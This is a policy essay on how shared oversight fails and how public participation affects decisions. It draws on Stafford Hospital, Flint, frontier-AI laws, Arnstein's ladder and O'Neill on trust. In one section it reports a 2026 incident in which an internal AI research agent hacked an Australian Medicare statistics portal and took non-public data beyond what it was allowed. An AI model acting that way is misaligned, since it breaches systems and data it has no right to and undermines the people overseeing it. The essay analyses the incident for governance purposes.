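The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge officials one at a time, holding them responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the harm, unless they acted under compulsion or could not reasonably have known better. He was dissatisfied with the two usual answers because blaming whoever is in charge punishes people for things they could not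 have known about, and blaming everyone together treats an official who objected the same as one who signed the order.

A monitor who shares oversight with others may be tempted to stay silent, on the grounds that somebody else would surely speak up. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose *n* overseers all know of a fault. Each gains *b* if it is fixed, but whoever raises it loses *c*, for example through a quarrel with the company. A single overseer speaks up whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but when there are several, each would rather wait for another to do it.

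If all *n* overseers behave alike, each stays silent with a probability *q* that makes speaking up and waiting equally attractive. Then *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), and the chance that nobody speaks up is *q*ⁿ. If the cost *c* is a fifth of the benefit *b*, that chance is zero with one overseer, 4% with two, 13% with five and 17% with ten. Extra monitors make it more likely that someone notices a fault, but they can also make it less likely that anyone acts on it. In laboratory versions of the game, people in larger groups volunteer less often, though the groups as a whole don't always do worse. Professional monitors may also care more about their duty than the model assumes.

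### Answering to several audiences

Monitors can also fail to act because they answer to people who want different things. In *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), Julia Black explained that an overseer without a state's full authority needs acceptance from groups that judge it by different tests. Some care whether it follows the law and proper procedure, and others whether it gets results or represents the people affected. She pointed out that satisfying one group may require doing exactly what another objects to.

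Readers would trust METR's work at Anthropic more if it published everything, but Anthropic would probably not have given it access on those terms. When a British parliamentary committee wanted the unredacted report, it had to ask Anthropic.

More accountability to one audience can therefore mean less to another, and an overseer under pressure will probably favour the audience it depends on most. Black added that overseers try to influence what their audiences expect, and that audiences' demands can change overseers. For example, a small advocacy group that adopts formal procedures to satisfy a regulator may lose the informality that made people willing to talk to it.

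### Stafford Hospital

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands were badly neglected. Some got no help eating or drinking, and some lay in soiled sheets. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, was cutting staff to save money. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2013 on why so many outside bodies had failed to stop the neglect.

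A regional health authority supervised the trust, and a local one bought its services. The Healthcare Commission checked the quality of care. Monitor, a separate regulator, oversaw the finances and management of foundation trusts, which were more independent than other hospitals. Committees of local councillors scrutinised the hospital, and volunteers sat on an official patients' forum. Francis found that these bodies tended to assume that checking or intervening was somebody else's job.

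In February 2008, Monitor granted the trust foundation status, a status the government meant for well-run hospitals. The Healthcare Commission was already worried about the trust's death rates and opened an investigation that spring, but the two regulators had not shared what they knew. It was also unclear who should prosecute. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, generally left clinical cases to the health regulator, which had weaker powers to prosecute.

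The patients' forum did no better. Its members spent much of their time on internal disputes, as did members of the Local Involvement Network that replaced it in 2008, although such networks could enter hospital premises and demand answers to their reports. Francis thought ministers had made matters worse by abolishing the older community health councils, which had professional staff and were fairly representative. Their replacements were small groups of volunteers who went through hardly any selection and had no duty to find out what other patients thought.

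Patients and relatives outside these official bodies did much more. Julie Bailey, whose mother died at the hospital in 2007, founded the campaign Cure the NHS, which collected other families' accounts and took them to regulators and ministers. Francis credited the uncovering of the truth partly to the analysis of death rates, but mostly to the persistence of patients and those close to them. Local family doctors voiced general concerns only after the Healthcare Commission had begun its investigation.

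### Flint

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing water from the Flint River to save money. A state-appointed manager was running the city and could overrule its elected council. Officials at the state's Department of Environmental Quality misread the federal rules and told the city that it didn't need to treat the water to prevent corrosion until it had completed a year of tests. The river water ate into old pipes and carried lead into people's homes.

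Flint residents complained almost at once about the water's colour and smell, and about rashes. In March 2015 the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager refused. The city relied on the state's advice, and state health officials explained away a rise in children's blood lead as a seasonal effect. The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought that the state's actions prevented it from stepping in. The EPA's inspector general later concluded that the office had the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order in June 2015, seven months before it did so.

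The evidence that ended the argument came from outside this chain. LeeAnne Walters, a resident with sick children, had her water tested and took the results to the EPA. An agency expert, Miguel Del Toral, wrote a warning memo that reached a journalist. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, sent residents 300 sampling kits, and they returned more than 250. In a tenth of those homes, the water contained at least 25 parts per billion of lead, above the federal action level of 15. In September, the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha showed that the share of young children with high blood lead had about doubled. State officials disputed the findings but accepted Hanna-Attisha's about a week later, and in October Flint went back to Detroit's water.

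The governor appointed a task force of five people, who reported in March 2016. They held the Department of Environmental Quality mainly responsible and also criticised the state health department, the emergency managers, the governor's office and the EPA. They credited residents, outside experts and journalists with exposing the danger. Michigan agreed to pay about $600 million towards a settlement with residents. The state's criminal cases against officials ended in 2023 without a conviction at trial.

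In both places the official overseers made correlated errors. Flint's city staff, state health officials and the EPA's regional office all relied on the same department's reassurances, so their agreement was weak evidence that the water was safe. Walters and Edwards tested the water itself. At Stafford, many agencies read what the trust had written, while Bailey's group listened to patients. In both places, outsiders with their own evidence provided a second chance to detect the problem.

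But Flint's residents could not turn on corrosion treatment, and Bailey could not close a ward. They had to persuade an official to act, which took longer because several officials had overlapping duties. In Flint, the delay lasted about 18 months.

Public inquiries investigate failures, not the mistakes that a second agency catches in time, so they are a poor guide to how often overlap helps. The two cases show how shared oversight breaks down, but they don't show that one agency would have done better. In the first months, Michigan's environment department was more or less the only body checking corrosion treatment, and it got the rule wrong.

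### Who must do what for frontier AI

Frontier AI now has a similar patchwork of overseers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on its risks and how far outside evaluators took part in assessing them. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Lawmakers considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea before passing the bill.

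The law lets companies design their own safety practices, on the reasoning that they know most about their own models, and the state then checks what they disclose. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer and colleagues support this approach as a way of gathering evidence for later rules. They also warn that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

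New York and Illinois followed California's example. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will give outsiders a role in oversight that they have only by invitation elsewhere in the United States.

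The EU has gone further in letting officials inspect AI models directly. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if necessary with access to the source code. Its scientific panel can prompt it to investigate. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or take it off the market. A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, also calls for outside evaluators to examine the most powerful models in most cases.

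The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at the other extreme. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

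British banks had adopted a similar scheme, known as the three lines of defence, before the 2008 financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the scheme had created a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. The accord at least puts one committee in charge of making sure problems get fixed, but that committee belongs to the company, and no one outside can ask it whether it did its job.

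| Arrangement | Who can compel information | Who must hear of an incident | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The attorney general, when investigating a violation | Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The state, including a new oversight office | The state, within 72 hours | Attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Independent auditors, from 2028 | State authorities | State authorities |
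| EU AI Act | The Commission, including through appointed experts | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission |
| White House Accord | Nobody outside the company | The company's own board committee | Nobody |

Federal agencies also test models by agreement with the companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for vetting models before release, and only companies that chose to take part would know the details.

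This secrecy makes it hard to hold officials to account. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the government can impose consequences on developers. But if outsiders cannot read the framework, they cannot tell whether an official applied it properly, applied it unfairly or ignored it.

### The Medicare breach

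An incident in Australia shows what these rules would have achieved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

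OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, to report a "security vulnerability" and offer a briefing. It used an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody opened the message until the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

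The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. The Australian government was responsible for only nine of those days. Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before sending the email. OpenAI's own review found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

None of the arrangements in the table would have guaranteed an earlier warning to Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises such a risk. A quiet break-in at a statistics portal probably falls outside this definition. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and the White House Accord did not exist.

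The EU's rules were the most demanding, but a report under them would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. Ordinary data breach laws did not help either, because they mostly require the organisation that lost the data to report it, and Services Australia did not know about the breach. Every incident rule in the table sends reports to the company's overseer, but the people whose system was damaged were the ones who needed the information.

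It was clearer who should answer for the breach than it had been at Stafford or Flint, because OpenAI had built the agent, had the logs and chose when to write. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October and conceded that the company had botched the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, stayed away, as Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

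In Bovens's terms, a forum questioned an actor, but consequences were harder to find. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the government's conduct as well as OpenAI's in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It judged OpenAI's disclosure too slow and badly made, but found the company constructive afterwards. It also found that Australian procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit an accident caused by an AI agent. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so nobody across the government considered its wider implications early on.

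Two years earlier, the national audit office had judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). That finding was mainly about recovering from a major attack, so acting on it might not have got the email read any sooner.

### Putting somebody in charge

One remedy for shared oversight is to merge the bodies that share it. Francis recommended a single regulator for the finances and quality of hospitals, because Monitor had approved a trust that the Healthcare Commission was about to investigate, but the government kept separate bodies. Australia now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry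 out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people competent to do this work would come from.

A single regulator can be captured or mistaken, and then nobody corrects it. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the same trade-off for international rules in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a central body would have more political power and could prevent companies or countries from choosing whichever forum is most favourable to them. But it would also be slower to set up and adapt, and its failure would do more damage.

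But a lead authority need not be the only body that looks for dangers. Anyone could report one, while a single named body would have to decide what to do about it and explain its decision. In the volunteer's dilemma, this keeps *n* at one for the duty to act while allowing as many monitors as possible. The law would also have to specify what happens if the lead authority stays silent. Tripartism would let a public interest group take the case to court.

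The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, some of which work against each other. Officials are to explore secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies, and to encourage the companies to locate research and training in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. The exchanges would teach officials a lot, but they would also create the close relationships that make regulators lenient. A government that has competed for a company's investment may also hesitate to fine it.

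A duty to respond costs less than a new regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar law for AI could require a company to publicly accept or reject each of an evaluator's findings within a fixed time, and then require the regulator to say whether the answer is satisfactory. A similar duty in Flint would have forced the state to answer Del Toral's memo.

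But a company can politely reject every recommendation and still comply. The patients' network at Stafford had a right to answers but got little out of it because it asked few hard questions. For incidents, the duty has to start earlier. Companies would need to notify whoever owns the affected system through a contact staffed day and night, and the recipient would have to acknowledge the message. PM&C recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports with deadlines.

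Lawmakers could also make auditors liable for what they miss, though the case of the French breast implant maker PIP shows how slowly this can work. PIP secretly used cheap industrial silicone while the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. After the fraud came out in 2010, women sued TÜV Rheinland in several countries. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the products, but had to act on signs of trouble. It left damages to national courts, and French judges spent years disagreeing about them.

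An AI auditor's duties would be even harder to define. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter. A court cannot easily find an auditor negligent if the profession has not agreed on what careful work is.

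If every overseer is liable for the whole loss, none of them gains by blaming the others, which addresses the problem of many hands. But a nonprofit with a $20 million budget would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster, so the threat of a billion-dollar claim would deter it from auditing at all without making it more careful. It would be more sensible to hold the nonprofit liable only for its share of the fault, and only when it ignored evidence it had. It could also lose its licence to audit.

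Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, described in the rapid review, that would target companies instead. A company would commit a crime if its AI model caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The company could not defend itself by showing that several other bodies had also missed the danger. But it could cite a favourable outside assessment as one of its reasonable steps, which would give companies a reason to hire assessors and to prefer lenient ones.

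## Participation that does not affect decisions

A company that has to show it took reasonable steps could also cite its public consultations. Consultations are cheap, and they look much the same to outsiders whether or not anyone used the answers. American city planners faced this problem in the 1960s.

### Arnstein's ladder

The US government's Model Cities programme gave cities money to rebuild poor neighbourhoods and expected them to involve the residents. Sherry Arnstein, the programme's former chief adviser on citizen participation, ranked the ways officials did this by how much power residents had over the final plan (*A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, 1969).

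| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to win support | Residents sign up for a new service centre that only refers them to the old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants as the problem | An agency offers childcare classes to a father whose baby died after a hospital sent it home |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain, and nobody can negotiate | A city official answers a complaint about unequal play areas with technical jargon |
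| 4. Consultation | People give opinions that officials may ignore | A mostly hostile crowd votes by show of hands on whether it wants a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | A few residents advise, and others decide | Hand-picked poor people join boards that can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and share decisions | Philadelphia residents get 5 of 11 seats and can hold up plans |
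| 7. Delegated power | Residents have the dominant say | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation gets 11 of 21 seats and most of the planning money |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | Poor farmers in Alabama elect the board of a marketing cooperative |

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder of citizen participation "nonparticipation", the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Most Model Cities programmes got no higher than placation, the top rung of tokenism. Of the first 75 cities, about 15 shared a significant amount of power with residents, and in all but one of those cities, residents had angrily demanded it.

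In Philadelphia, for example, officials presented an application of more than 400 pages at a hastily called meeting and asked for an endorsement. A community spokesman threatened to protest the application unless residents got a couple of weeks to review it. The residents used the time to rewrite the section on their own role, and the city sent their version to Washington word for word.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, because neither officials nor poor residents are a single bloc and a real programme might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only power, so a committee near the top can still be unrepresentative or decide badly. Government staff found that the residents who took part in Model Cities were more often upwardly mobile workers than unemployed, young or militant people. Arnstein also took seriously the objections that community control could cost more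 and that opportunists could exploit it.

### A test of influence

To judge whether participation was more than symbolic, it helps to ask whether a reader can trace participants' comments to a change in the decision or a published reason for rejecting them, and whether participants could have delayed or stopped the decision. Outsiders can often answer both questions from public documents.

In Philadelphia the answer to both questions was yes. Denver's planners consulted residents, who had much less power than those in Philadelphia but still changed the plan. The planners had assumed that people who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers gave them credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions. Consultation can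 therefore work when officials are willing to learn, but it gives residents little protection when officials are not.

Publishing the reasons for rejecting a suggestion helps even the people who made it. They can check the reasoning, show it to a journalist, or make the suggestion again when circumstances change. But published responses don't reliably show who influenced a decision. Officials can credit participants with a change they had already planned, and powerful participants can get what they want in private, without leaving a record. An assessment should therefore ask separately whether participants can delay or stop a decision.

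Participants may also influence how questions are answered without having any say in which questions are asked. Arnstein described survey after survey in which poor mothers said they most wanted play areas for small children. Most of them did not know what else was possible, and might have ranked free health insurance higher if they had. A city that built the play areas could trace its decision to the mothers' answers, but officials had already narrowed the choice.

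Counting meetings or committees is easier than checking whether they affected decisions. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores countries partly on their governments' mechanisms for including civil society in AI policy. The 2026 edition puts more weight on evidence of implementation, which should help, since a committee can meet for years without changing a policy.

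### Rules written by consensus

American negotiated rulemaking gives participants more influence than an ordinary consultation. A federal agency sets up a committee of firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee tries to reach consensus on a proposed rule, which means unanimity unless the members unanimously accept something less. The agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal and invites comments from everyone else.

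Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) examined both claims in *Assessing Consensus*. The procedure had produced only 35 final rules in thirteen years, while Coglianese estimated that the ordinary procedure produced over 3,000 a year.

An earlier study had found that four negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 2.1 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for the agency's more substantial rules overall. When Coglianese included all twelve of the EPA's completed negotiated rules, the average rose to 2.8 years. Three more were still unfinished, and if the agency had issued them at the end of 1996, the average would have been 3.1 years. His method also understated how long negotiation took, because he counted from the date the agency announced a committee and left out the preparation before that. Negotiation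 took more of the participants' time as well.

Coglianese found in court records that six of the twelve negotiated EPA rules (50%) were challenged, compared with about 26% of EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991 and 35% of significant rules under two major statutes. Officials and scholars had often repeated that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, and a government review claimed that negotiation had cut the figure to 20%. Coglianese found that the 80% figure was only a rough guess.

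Twelve rules are few, so luck could explain part of the difference. If the true lawsuit rate for negotiated rules were 35%, six or more of the twelve would face a lawsuit about 21% of the time. If it were 20%, that would happen only about 2% of the time. This is strong evidence against the claim that negotiation had cut the lawsuit rate to 20%, but it does not establish that negotiation causes lawsuits.

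Some of the lawsuits came from committee members. An asbestos industry group signed a limited consensus statement on asbestos in schools and then challenged the rule. The American Petroleum Institute helped negotiate a rule on cleaner petrol and sued within ten days of its publication. Other lawsuits came from groups that had no seat on the committee. After the committee on wood furniture coatings agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", three such chemical trade associations sued.

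Lawsuits do not prove that the negotiations were symbolic. Coglianese pointed out that most challenges to EPA rules end without a judge's decision, and that firms and groups often keep cooperating with the agency while suing it. A participant who can go to court has some power to delay a decision. But a regulator or AI company that gives outsiders real influence should not expect them to stop objecting in return.

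### Which kinds of participation improve results

Coglianese measured time and lawsuits, which leaves open whether participation improves decisions. In *Pathways to Implementation* (2020), Jager, Newig and colleagues coded 307 published cases of public environmental decision-making. They compared the cases by how participants communicated, how much power participants had, and how strong the environmental provisions were in the resulting plans, agreements or permits.

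Participation was generally associated with stronger provisions, particularly when participants communicated intensively and were given power to decide. This seemed to be because their views moved closer together and they became more capable of taking part.

Agencies that care about the environment might also be more willing to share power, so their goals, rather than power-sharing, could explain the strong provisions. The researchers later controlled for those goals in 305 cases from 22 Western democracies. The power to shape decisions remained the most consistent predictor of strong provisions. Intense communication predicted stronger conservation measures but not stronger protection of people's health from pollution.

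Provisions were also stronger when participants favoured environmental protection. Giving power to a panel on which polluters hold most seats may therefore weaken a decision.

The cases came from published studies, which may favour unusually good or bad examples, and a strong provision in a plan does not guarantee cleaner water. Even so, the pattern supports Arnstein's emphasis on power and suggests that a long, friendly discussion may not improve protection against every kind of harm.

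### Residents' plans for cleaner air in California

California's AB 617, a 2017 law, is meant to give people in heavily polluted neighbourhoods more say over air quality. According to UC Davis, it supports plans in 19 communities, where residents, local organisations, public agencies and businesses sit on steering committees.

The plans have had some effect. UC Davis reports that the plan for Wilmington, Carson and West Long Beach, near Los Angeles, includes several regulations on refineries, ports and warehouses. But EHN's *California’s local clean air program for frontline neighborhoods faces uncertain future* explains that the plans themselves have no legal authority. The plan for Richmond, in the San Francisco Bay Area, targets emissions from Chevron's refinery and calls for a move away from fossil fuels. The city's economy still depends on the refinery, and the committee cannot force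 the company or the city to follow the plan.

Other bodies also make many of the decisions that affect the air. Cities and counties, for example, decide where developers may build warehouses. A UC Davis report by Jonathan London and Peter Nguyen (2025) recommended requiring cities and counties to make land-use and permit decisions compatible with the residents' plans. A bill called SB 1075 would go some way towards this. According to the California Legislature's (2026) summary before an April hearing, the bill would require local land-use decisions to align with certain plans and let the state attorney general review and suspend those decisions.

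That would strengthen the residents' position considerably, because a decision that ignored their plan could at least be delayed. An earlier proposal, the California Legislature's *AB849*, dealt with the other half of the test. It describes agencies declaring measures infeasible in writing after 30 days of public comment. Residents would then know which measures an agency had rejected and could dispute its reasons, though the written finding would not force a refinery to cut its emissions.

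### Drafting the EU's code of practice

Drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the EU's AI Act involved many more people. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including developers, academics, publishers and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the European Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the text.

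Participants did not have equal standing. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office could invite model providers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society, academics and others could "support" the process. The chairs held separate workshops with the providers. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl complained that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access, while other participants mostly had to submit questions online and vote on which ones the chairs should answer.

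Talking to the developers separately made sense, because a rule about testing is useless if nobody can carry out the test. But the meetings also let companies argue for weaker duties when the groups most likely to object were not there. Publishing a detailed record of each workshop would have kept most of the benefit and made the lobbying easier to see.

Participants also had little time to comment, which favours organisations with enough staff to respond quickly. They had two weeks for the first draft in November and just under three weeks for the third in March. The comment period for the second ran over Christmas and New Year.

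The biggest dispute was over discrimination. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to address. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that they only had to consider. Digital rights groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act. Both sides can cite the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models but also lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk can damage.

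The final code, published on 10 July 2025, still singled out only four risks that every developer of such models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But it also required developers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The critics may have won this partial concession, but nobody can be sure, because the chairs explained their general approach and did not reply to individual comments.

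Civil society groups could not have stopped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers had more power because signing was voluntary, and a code that no major company signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, but the option to refuse gave them a bargaining position that civil society groups lacked, however many took part.

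### AI summits

International AI summits give the public even less influence. Before the first one, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts signed a letter complaining that the event excluded the people AI would affect most.

The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 made more room for civil society. More than 10,000 citizens and about 200 organisations and experts answered a consultation beforehand, and civil society groups took part in events around the summit. About 60 countries then endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement did not explain how governments had used the answers, so the consultation's effect is hard to trace.

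Governments, by contrast, could refuse to sign the statement, as the United States and Britain did. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A trade union that found it equally vague could criticise it but did not have the option of refusing to sign.

A summit can still help outsiders by setting a deadline. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Several missed the deadline, and campaigners could name them because the promise was public, but no summit body had the power to demand an explanation.

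### Consultation inside AI companies

Much of what the public might want to influence is settled earlier, when a company decides what to build. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares what official guidance recommends with what AI practitioners do. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 practitioners and interviews with ten of them.

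The guidance mostly recommended involving people to give them more power over decisions, to understand a system's setting better and to anticipate harm. Practitioners had more commercial aims. In the survey, 58% said they involved people to understand their needs, while only 11% wanted to give those affected by the system a say.

While 28% said that their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public in developing it. So at most one in seven teams whose system affected the public had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, and 11% had involved such people.

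Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. For the general public, though, 4% of 130 is only about five people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Timing limited people's influence too. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Both usually happen after the company has settled the system's purpose and main features. None of the ten interviewees said that their company had set the system's objective together with its users or the people it would affect. One interviewee had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they would "do a bit" only if bad press threatened the company's figures.

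Most of the survey's respondents came from an online research platform and described their own work on a single system, so the percentages are rough. The survey also covers many kinds of commercial AI, and companies that build frontier models may behave differently.

Some of those companies have tried broader consultation. In 2023 Anthropic invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this exercise on respect for disability rights. Outsiders can trace that change to what participants said. But Anthropic chose the participants, decided which of their ideas to adopt and could have ignored them all.

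### The case for organised disagreement

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to challenge companies' decisions as well as advise on them. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and a process that aims for consensus can hide this disagreement. A company that runs the process also decides whom to invite, which questions to ask and which advice to take. Polls can miss a threat that falls mainly on a small group, because the majority may not notice it.

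If critics can later overturn a decision or embarrass the company over it, the company has a reason to listen to them before it decides. Cohen and Suzor think this requires groups able to organise, power divided among several bodies, and information that does not come only from the company. They want critics to be able to contest decisions as well as be consulted on them, but part of their argument also supports the stronger view that campaigners do more good by opposing a company from outside than by joining its panels.

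Arnstein's figures give that view some support. Angry demands preceded power-sharing in about 14 of the 15 cities that achieved it. Residents may also have protested in many of the other 60 cities and got nothing. But unless they protested in at least 70 of the 75 cities, the success rate was higher in cities with protests than in those without. At 70, both rates would be 20%, with success in 14 of the 70 cities with protests and one of the five without. Even a higher success rate would not show that protest worked, because well-organised neighbourhoods may be better at both protesting and negotiating.

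Defenders of participation reply that protest alone rarely gives campaigners access or technical detail. AIDS activists got officials' attention by demonstrating, but they changed the design of drug trials only after learning the science and sitting on the committees. In AI, METR learned that one employee in Anthropic's survey had never answered the crucial question because METR could write to the company and ask. A demonstration would not have revealed that. Activists in San Francisco have put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which is hard for a company to ignore but does not show how safely the cars drive.

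Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that groups often lack the expertise, money and formal routes to challenge a company, but say that organising lets them pool what they have. They also warn that official routes can absorb activists' energy, and that some protest has to happen outside those routes.

Working inside a company and pressing it from outside can help each other if different organisations take them on. Outside pressure makes it harder for a company to ignore the people on its panels, and those people can give campaigners facts that make their demands harder to dismiss. In Philadelphia one organisation did both, but a group that works inside an AI company usually accepts limits on what it can reveal. For example, campaigners could press OpenAI much harder about the models it uses only internally if Transluce were free to publish what it learns about them.

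## Whether participation raises public trust

Governments and companies that involve outsiders in oversight usually hope the public will trust them more. That may well happen, but a company can gain trust by inviting a nonprofit to take part and then ignoring it. Greater trust benefits the public only if the oversight has improved as well.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the British philosopher Onora O'Neill recalled Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up the weapons first, then the food, and trust last. She did not conclude that rulers should seek as much trust as possible. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 talk to auditors, she complained that public debate dwells on whom people trust and neglects who deserves to be trusted.

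Opinion polls measure only whom people trust. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. People can hold such attitudes towards a whole profession without any evidence. Finding out who is trustworthy is much harder, because dishonest people have to hide their dishonesty. Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust both do harm. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the measles vaccine and left their children exposed to the disease.

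In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called having more trust "a stupid aim". She said that people asked whether they trust somebody should reply "To do what?" She might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She wanted people to judge whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. By that test, people could reasonably trust METR to judge how fast AI research is moving without trusting it to judge whether chatbots harm teenagers.

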